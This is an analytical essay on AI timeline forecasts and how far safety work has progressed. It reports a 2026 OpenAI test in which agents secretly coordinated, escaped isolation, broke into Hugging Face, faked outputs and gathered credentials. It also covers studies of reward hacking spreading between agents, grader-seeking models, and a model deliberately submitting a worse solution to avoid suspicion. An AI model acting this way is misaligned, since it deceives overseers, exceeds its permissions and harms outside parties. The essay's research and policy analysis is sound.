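Some people who build AI give estimates in between. In September, Patel spoke to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and two other researchers for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). A Chinese article about the conversation, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), reports that Schulman thinks AI might surpass top experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three to four years. All three researchers found it credible that AI researchers' productivity would rise tenfold within two years.

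Patel also asked them what the most likely reason would be if no explosion had happened by 2036. Schulman said that each new model seems astonishing at first and rather dull after some use, and thought this could go on for longer than people expect because models lack judgement. Beren Millidge suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cope with the real world. Charlie O'Neill answered that further progress may need a fundamentally new method, which existing AI might be unable to invent.

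George Hotz, whose company, comma, makes hardware about as complex as a phone, thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion overrate what intelligence can do. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog *the singularity is nearer*, he describes wrong parts, failed components and chips that take three months to make. A clever program can't make a cargo ship sail faster. These limits are a good reason to doubt that AI will rebuild the physical economy in a year, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI research, much of which is writing software for chips that companies already own.

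In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) thinks AI may transform coding and mathematics but leave other fields largely unaffected, as earlier technologies did. Most of the money invested in data centres would then be lost. He currently finds this outcome slightly more plausible than superintelligence, citing a chart in which spending on AI use has levelled off, but says nobody can tell for sure.

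### Does automated research accelerate?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that METR's results strongly support the claim that AI will soon automate AI research. People often conflate this with a second claim, that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, for which he sees only moderate new support. Without that acceleration, safety researchers would still have months with each generation of AI, even once AI is doing most of the research.

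Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the second claim in terms of the returns to software research. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

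2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Small differences add up, as one can see by assuming that the first doubling takes three months:

| r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 6 years |
| 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.25 | About 17 months |
| 2 | About 10 months |

This simple version leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If labour counts for a share w of the research effort and experiments for the rest, progress speeds up only when w × r is above 1. If the two count equally, as Cotra assumes, r would have to be above 2. Better algorithms might reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would lower that threshold, but nobody knows by how much.

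Davidson says of METR's results that extra labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power. That rules out the strongest claims that the need for experiments limits progress. A shortage could still come later, which he always considered more likely. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers might not find them without bigger training runs.

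Data might be another limit. Patel commissioned a study of training data and model designs released between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, work that AI researchers do and AI could take over. Cindy Wu objected to Patel that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into scores that an AI can't get by cheating. Patel answers that good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. But a good score may not be enough, as Epoch AI's test showed.

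### How earlier forecasts fared

The people who now forecast 2027 have moved their dates both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's first scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI taking over AI research in that year. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A significant reason was that the group had come to expect less help from AI before full automation, and METR's results now suggest that this expectation was wrong.

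In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date closer again. Kokotajlo's median for when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup they now think Anthropic had reached by November. They put that speedup five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario.

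Other forecasters have also been surprised in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025. By that August, the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 the year before, which was faster but not dramatically so. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. People invented reasoning models, so the acceleration doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development.

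Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, gives a more useful kind of forecast. It calls a real fourfold speedup of labour very unlikely, but sets out in advance what one would mean. Overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, and its median forecast for AI matching people at AI research would move from five years away to perhaps two and a half, or late 2028. METR's results imply a speedup close to that. Late 2028 is still soon, but it is a year or more later than most of the dates in the AI Futures Project's table.

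### What to look for in 2027

The clearest test is whether progress keeps getting faster. If automation compounds, Anthropic's pace should rise well above twice the old rate, and METR's figure for all developers from 1.4 towards 2 or more. If the pace stays at about double, AI could still automate research soon, but the case for an explosion would be weaker. A return to the old rate would suggest the past year was mostly a one-off jump.

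It would help to know how much faster researchers are working, as well as how fast the models improve. If AI made labour 50 times faster but progress only doubled, a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably be the reason, and Erdil's view would be much more plausible. If progress rose along with labour, the evidence would favour Kokotajlo's view.

AI would also have to start making the contributions that METR found missing. The short forecasts would look more likely if, for example, AI invented a training method by itself and several companies adopted it because it beat their own researchers' methods. An increase in code per engineer would be much weaker evidence. Quiggin's view would gain support if AI kept transforming programming and mathematics while businesses in other fields found little use for it.

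If 2027 ends without anything close to a superhuman AI researcher, the AI Futures Project's main forecast will have been wrong, while Mowshowitz's will have a year left. But the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and Anthropic has already begun to. The longer companies hold back, the less a year without such a researcher would count against the short forecasts. To judge those forecasts, outsiders would then need to know how fast research could have gone, and Anthropic redacted that kind of information in November.

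## How much safety work remains, and how anyone would know it was done

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The deadline is now about seven months away.

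### The Superalignment plan

The team didn't expect to work out for itself how to control a superintelligence. It wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do the rest. Before trusting this researcher, the team needed:

- a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate its work
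- automated searches for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in its internal workings
- a trial of the whole process, in which the team would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods caught the worst of them.

OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without giving it the promised fifth of the company's computing power. Leike now does similar work at Anthropic, and most of the plan exists in some form. AI agents can correct known faults in small models, AI helps people oversee other AI, and researchers routinely train misaligned models to test their methods.

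But OpenAI wrote in a footnote to the announcement that the team would also have to persuade other machine learning and safety researchers that it had succeeded. By that standard, the work is a long way from done. Estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity still run from Dalrymple's 5–8% to above 90% at MIRI. Some of that spread comes from disagreements about politics and timing, but nobody has an argument for safety that most of these people accept.

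### The Hugging Face incident

Some of the most detailed evidence about the state of safety work comes from a failure during an OpenAI test in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each AI agent had to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company.

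METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, covers the main week. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the only other option on an impossible task was to cheat.

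Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains in a summary that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and thought the scorer would also check how they got the answer. So they spent days trying to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were produced.

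Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident, along with cheating, persisting on tasks that seem impossible, and communicating without authorisation.

OpenAI's slowness to notice is at least as worrying as what the agents did. An agent left the first note for others on 12 May, during training. One OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were in contact again. OpenAI discovered them on 19 July, more than two months after the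 first note and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. In Carlsmith's terms, safety progress had fallen behind, and risk evaluation was too weak to show it.

Some details are reassuring. OpenAI was running the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had faked, but these were all small, easily noticed trials. The agents were trying to get a passing score, not to control the world. Still, some began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group later, roughly as the old argument about gathering resources predicts.

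The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". They also didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies would be enough. OpenAI has since isolated its agents more strictly, restricted their internet access and put more computing power into monitoring their reasoning. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own assurance that these changes will work.

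OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### How cheating spreads

Controlled experiments show how cheating can spread from one AI agent to a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The study covered 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Most of the results below come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

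| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 70% |
| An empty record on an earlier problem | 32% |

The reviewer in the fourth row approved only one of 172 cheats. A third of the agents cheated anyway, perhaps because they could still learn how from the rejected cheats. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough if other agents can see it.

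Agents sometimes cheated without an example. In teams with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round, and Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents that were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

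This makes rare misbehaviour much more important. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would ever start something like the message board at OpenAI. A developer testing agents one at a time would probably never see it happen. But if the developer runs 20,000 of them, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%,

and others may then follow. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

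The study also found that warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning 12 did, and after two warnings only 2. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, warnings worked much less well, and 82% still cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That suggests training can prevent such cheating, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

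Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Nobody yet knows how often such cheating would start and spread in ordinary use.

### Working for the grader

The agents at OpenAI spent days thinking about how a scorer would judge them. Training may encourage this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intend, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically.

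Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish seeking reward from doing what developers want. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. If a model is trying only to do what its developers want, what the grader rewards should make no difference.

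They applied the method to versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended on the grader. It was usually honest if it had learned that honesty would score well, so a developer who tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty would have thought it trustworthy. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though by varying amounts.

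These versions never became products, and safety training might have reduced the tendency. Højmark and colleagues doubt that the usual methods would be enough. A model that predicts its grader well gets the same high scores as an honest one, so training cannot penalise it. They expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning and models become better at recognising their situation.

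### What has improved

Current models are much better behaved than these experiments may suggest. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned" to him. He said he would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over a median human's, but he was still very worried about future systems.

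Outsiders can also learn more than they used to. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data.

Some evidence also suggests that effort can reduce the risk. Greenblatt told Transformer that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", and has written that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, also thinks safe AI is possible but doubts that companies will build it without regulation. He says companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks that people accept from nuclear reactors.

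The two set very different standards for when the work is done, though they don't disagree about whether it is possible. Reducing the risk from Irving's 50% to 7% would be a large improvement, but 7% would still be thousands of times too high for a nuclear regulator.

### What researchers expect

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces Hubinger's reply. Hubinger agreed that people at these companies really believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. He thinks Anthropic is doing what it can, but he wrote that there is still no plan for aligning a superintelligence and that researchers are "not clearly on track" to manage it.

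This is compatible with what he wrote about current models a year earlier. Good behavior in a model whose work people can still check may be weak evidence of how a model will behave when they can't check its work.

Paul Christiano makes a similar distinction. In Patel's summary, better graders and fixes for cheating should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

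Several approaches together could do better than even. If three each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were independent, at least one would work with a probability of

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

They probably aren't independent, because most depend on someone correctly judging a model's behaviour. Developers would also have to know which of the three had worked.

Irving, until recently chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, says his 50% isn't a precise estimate. He means that several basic disagreements about AI remain open. He doesn't expect evidence to settle them until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. Someone who expected decisive evidence to arrive in time could reasonably wait for it.

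Employees of the leading companies seem increasingly worried too. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Many employees reportedly think the most powerful internal models may never be safe to release. Their concern is worth taking seriously because these sources have seen systems that outside researchers haven't. But two dozen people can't show what most employees think, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

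Surveys show how AI researchers view the risks, but they don't show directly whether safety research is on schedule. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The average was 15% to 20%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked about different things, so they don't show that opinion has shifted. Someone might also want a slowdown because of jobs or the concentration of power. It would be more useful to ask researchers how likely it is that alignment will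 be ready before superintelligence, and what evidence would change their answer.

### Why good results may mislead

Tests on today's systems could mislead developers even if they ran every test perfectly. Højmark and colleagues give the example of an AI that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. It did well on X-rays like those it had trained on, but nobody could rely on it elsewhere.

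MIRI and Carlsmith both stress that a superintelligence would work in conditions no test can reproduce. Recent evidence shows that smaller changes in conditions can also affect a model's behavior. In Vaid's study, a model cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone, but the same, unmodified model cheated 94% of the time after it saw a teammate get away with cheating.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, when asked to choose between a user's preference and a grader's, treated the choice as a test and sided with the user. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

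Suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned before testing, and an aligned model passes any given test 99% of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability that a model is aligned after passing them all depends on how often a misaligned model would also pass.

| Chance that a misaligned model passes each test | Probability of alignment after 1 pass | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
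| 50% | 66% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 51% | 60% |
| 99% | 50% | 50% |

Ten tests almost settle whether a model is misaligned if it makes no effort to hide its faults, but they provide hardly any evidence if it recognises nearly all of the tests. If a misaligned model passes as often as an aligned one, no number of tests will distinguish the two.

Developers can try to get around this by reading a model's reasoning or examining its internal workings. The Hugging Face agents wrote down much of what they were doing, so the investigators could reconstruct their motives. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may act on what it believes about its grader without writing that belief down. Monitoring helps only if someone understands what it finds. OpenAI had evidence of the message board in May. Christiano told Patel that companies probably don't have mature enough risk assessment and governance to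 notice when things start to go wrong.

Russell's standard would be hard to demonstrate even with an honest model. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million tries, developers would need about three million tries without a failure. Those tries would also have to resemble the situations in which failure would matter.

### Safety cases as a gate

If tests alone can't show that a system is safe, a developer needs a safety case that combines test results with other evidence. Some people want permission to continue development to depend on the safety case. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a new model won't cause harm or escape human control, and if it couldn't, it would have to stop development until it had dealt with their concerns.

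In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) gives two main objections, one of which is that the gate would come too late. It would apply when a company wants to deploy a model, but weak security could let someone steal the methods behind a dangerous model before then, or even before the company has built it. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to rivals than stopping now, and it may leave too little time to negotiate.

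The other objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a good safety case for a dangerously capable model. Auditors would have to rely on confusing and disputed judgements while under great pressure to let development continue. They would probably approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Without a clear standard, they might also favour some companies over others.

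Westover adds that a gate could discourage companies from releasing models or running risky tests, so the public would know less about what AI can do. It could also delay development too long, letting an adversary get ahead. The concern about delay is in slight tension with the worry that auditors would approve too much, but both could happen, with strict auditors in one country and lenient ones in another.

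The best defence of safety cases starts from the same fact as Westover's second objection. If nobody can make a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, an honest auditor should refuse to approve it. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, where Carlsmith thinks it belongs, so the company must stop when nobody knows whether the model is safe. Without that requirement, the company can treat a lack of clear evidence of danger as permission to go ahead.

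To make a safety case, a company also has to write down its assumptions. A case for OpenAI's July tests would presumably have relied on a barrier that kept the agents from reaching the internet or one another. Outside experts could have tried to break that barrier. The team that saw agents break it in May would have known that this undermined the whole case and that someone had to stop the tests.

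The objection about timing depends partly on a narrow version of the gate. Governments could require a safety case before a company starts training a model or uses it internally, and could count theft among the dangers. Some risk from stolen algorithms would remain, but the check would come earlier, when there is more time to prevent harm.

Whether auditors would really reject unsafe models is harder to settle. Suppose 30% of the models that companies submit are unsafe, and auditors reject 60% of those and 10% of the safe ones. Out of every 100 models submitted, they would approve 12 unsafe ones and 63 safe ones, so 16% of the approved models would be unsafe. That is about half the original 30%, but still far too much if one failure could kill everyone. If approval led companies to drop other precautions, this gain could disappear.

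Westover's own proposals don't require auditors to judge each model. As a stopgap, the AI Futures Project would restrict the use of new models or computing power for AI research, and meanwhile develop a real science of risk assessment. That seems sensible while safety cases are so immature. But a fixed limit provides no evidence about when it is safe to lift it, so whoever decides that will need something very like a safety case.

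Better investigations of failures could help to build that science. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, including the "motives" behind an agent's behaviour, The Decoder reports. Motives matter because a fall in recorded incidents could have several causes. After OpenAI's changes, its agents may stop trying to cheat, keep trying and fail, or succeed without anyone noticing. An experiment like Højmark and colleagues' could help to distinguish between these possibilities. If a model stayed honest after learning that honesty would lose it the reward, that would be much better evidence than a clean record.

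## How much safety a month of delay buys

How long developers should wait depends on how quickly safety work lowers the risk. Amodei thinks a year or two could lower it greatly. The AI Futures Project wants development spread over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", as one of its members put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). The wait Bostrom finds best ranges from zero to decades, largely because he tries different rates of safety progress. All three assume some rate at which waiting lowers the risk, but nobody has measured it.

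In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out what would follow if one group's guesses were right. The results are useful mainly for showing which guesses matter.

### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, such as using a powerful AI that might turn on people. Step risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan compares them to mountain climbing, where climbers face some risk each day they spend high up and some on each stretch they climb.

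Slowing down adds state risk, because people spend longer with each generation of AI. It doesn't change step risk, because developers still have to take every step. A slowdown therefore makes people safer only if AI safety improves in the meantime.

Gan uses the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). In an invented example, development takes ten months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.05 altogether, so the total is 0.15 and the chance of catastrophe is 14%. At half the speed, development takes 20 months, so the total rises to 0.25 and the chance to 22%. The slower course is safer only if the extra time lets researchers cut that total by more than 40%.

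*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues for speed on the grounds that if the world is passing through a dangerous period that better technology will end, moving faster means spending less time in it. It also argues that bringing a risky experiment forward doesn't change its risk. In the paper's 2025 version, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero if any risky technology already exists.

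That is a good argument against a permanent halt, but it applies much less to a pause for safety work, because the 2024 result holds only when all technologies, including the protective ones, speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up the dangerous technology alone makes catastrophe certain.

For AI, however, Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of building it, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book. If so, waiting adds little risk at first, but becomes risky once the AI that people are living with is itself dangerous.

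### Why a monthly limit takes 17 months of work

Gan combines the two risks with safety knowledge in one formula:

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard of each unit of capability gained, and v is the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards by the same proportion. Knowledge gained early also protects people from every later model.

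The scenario covers takeoff, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest and improving fastest.

A regulator then makes two promises. The first is to keep the combined hazard from three leading companies within a limit, which Gan sets at 0.0492 a month, or roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe each month. The second is that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

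Whether the regulator can keep both promises is a matter of arithmetic:

1. Without any safety work, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. People would have about a 6% chance of getting through a single month.
2. That is about 57 times the limit. Since 2^5.8 is about 57, safety work has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. At a company's usual effort, with 5% of its computing power on safety, each halving takes about eight months. Putting all its computing power on safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because the returns diminish. A halving then takes 2.9 months.
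4. The whole job therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
5. The time available is 18 + 12 = 30 months.

If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the job would take over 34 months and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. The break-even point is 17.2 / 30, or 0.57 times the assumed productivity. Below that, no plan works, whatever order the research is done in. The real threshold is higher, because a company that used all its computing power on safety for 30 months would have none left for building the next model.

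The monthly limit also protects less than it seems to. Staying at the limit, a hazard of 0.0492 per month, for 30 months gives about a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than going at full speed. Gan's plans do far better only because they stay well below the limit most of the time.

### Learning first, then catching up

The "learn-then-replay" plan comes closest to the theoretical minimum. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't make its AI any more capable. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

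The company gives up little in the second phase because it keeps adding chips. Gan assumes that its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. Research that would have taken half of its computing power at the start of the year then takes an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the chance falls to 2%. If it is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive, another plan might keep both promises, but Gan neither finds one nor rules one out.

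Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, but they would lose only 13% of the value they would otherwise get over five years, because AI services grow so fast in the scenario that most of that value comes near the end. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, the company could instead learn for seven and a half months and then share its computing power among all three uses. Customers would then lose about 4% over five years, and the risk would again be 8%.

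A company probably could not carry out the full version. It would have no customers for two and a half years, yet Gan assumes it would keep doubling its computing power every six months. Companies buy those chips with revenue and with money from investors who hope for revenue, so a government would probably have to pay instead.

The plan also relies on early knowledge still applying to much stronger models. If half of it became useless by the end of takeoff, learning first would require more productive safety research than Gan assumes. MIRI expects far more than half to become useless.

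### When the month comes

In Gan's scenario, a one-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. This calculation uses Gan's formula and assumes that the company then develops AI at the original pace. Pausing for a month later in takeoff reduces the risk by less. From about month 16, with safety work at its usual level, waiting another month *raises* the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little development left that new knowledge could make safer.

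This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to hurry at first and pause once AGI exists, because Gan's main scenario has no "safety windfall". Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, Gan finds that pausing at the start is still best. Waiting until about month nine is best only if early knowledge also loses half its value. In that case, delaying a year-long pause lowers the remaining risk from 30% to 27%.

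Some ways of slowing down could raise the risk of catastrophe if safety research turned out to achieve nothing. Lifland and colleagues suggested making companies do AI research with older models. Gan tests a strict version, with models 21 months old, and finds that in this worst case it would raise the risk by about 17 percentage points, because it causes most of its delay late in takeoff. Lifland and colleagues also suggested reserving a minimum share of computing power for customers and for safety research, for example 70% and 25%. A similar rule would raise the risk by only about five points in the worst case. In ten versions of the scenario where safety research does achieve something, the computing-power rule always lowers the risk, by 15 to 71 points. The effect of the older-models rule ranges from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase.

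### The guess behind the numbers

Gan says these figures are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the year's lead all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and the rate of safety progress comes from it indirectly. The group judged that requiring safety cases would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that a month of ordinary safety work must then remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The scenario therefore can't show how much a month of delay reduces risk, because it assumes an answer based on the group's judgment.

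The estimate depends almost entirely on which opinion it starts from. The calculation in the table below is not Gan's. It assumes a constant rate and ignores the state risk of waiting, so it is only a rough guide.

| A year's pause would cut a 75% risk to | Hazard removed each month | Risk after two years | Wait until the risk is 10% | Wait until the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 17% | 2.6 years | 5 years |
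| 60% | 3% | 45% | 6 years | 12 years |
| 70% | 1% | 65% | 18 years | 35 years |

In the first row, Amodei's two years reduce the risk a great deal, though the remaining 17% is still terrible. In the second, the AI Futures Project's decade looks about right. In the third, the work takes a generation or more, as MIRI expects. People who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore support completely different policies, and none of them could prove the others wrong.

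The benefit of a month's delay also depends on the starting risk. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. If developing AI at full speed carried a 25% risk, the first month of delay would lower it to about 23%, a drop of two percentage points instead of three.

### Safety work without a delay

Developers can also do more safety work in the same number of months. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens if the extra computing power for this work is diverted from customers, so that AI capabilities advance on the same schedule.

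At full speed in this scenario, half the computing power goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Customers then give up 11.5% of the value they would have received during takeoff, roughly two months' worth. If the company spreads this loss evenly, the safety share rises to about 15% and the risk falls from 75% to 58%. If most of the loss comes early, the safety share starts at more than a third and returns to 5% by about month 15, and the risk falls to 51%. With a starting risk of 25%, taking most of the loss early reduces the risk to 14%.

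Spending early works better because knowledge gained at the start protects people throughout takeoff, and because customers lose less while the company still has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

These results depend on the same guess about the rate, and a 51% risk would still be a reason to stop. But they weaken the idea that more safety requires delay. A company that says it can't slow down could still move computing power from customers to safety without falling behind a rival in capability. There seems to be room for this, since Gan cites Anthropic's figures for one week of 2026, when safety used about 6% of the company's research computing power.

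### Research that has to happen in order

In Gan's model, each month of safety work removes the same proportion of the hazard. *A note about differential technological development* (Nate Soares, 2022) describes a kind of research for which this assumption would be badly wrong.

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of them side by side, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take one person 25 years, and adding people can't speed them up. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anything that brings AGI two years closer would leave too little time to finish the four long pieces, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the other work.

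In this example, the safety gained from a month of delay depends on when that month falls. The first 24 years add almost no safety by themselves, and nearly all the gain comes in the final year. An observer who measured progress before then might conclude that waiting was pointless.

Soares thinks observing how models behave is mostly work that many people can do at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is not. Byrnes similarly argues that new concepts may take years. On Soares's view, if the short forecasts are right and two years remain, AI would have to speed up the pieces of work that take 25 years by more than 12 times, however much it sped up the rest.

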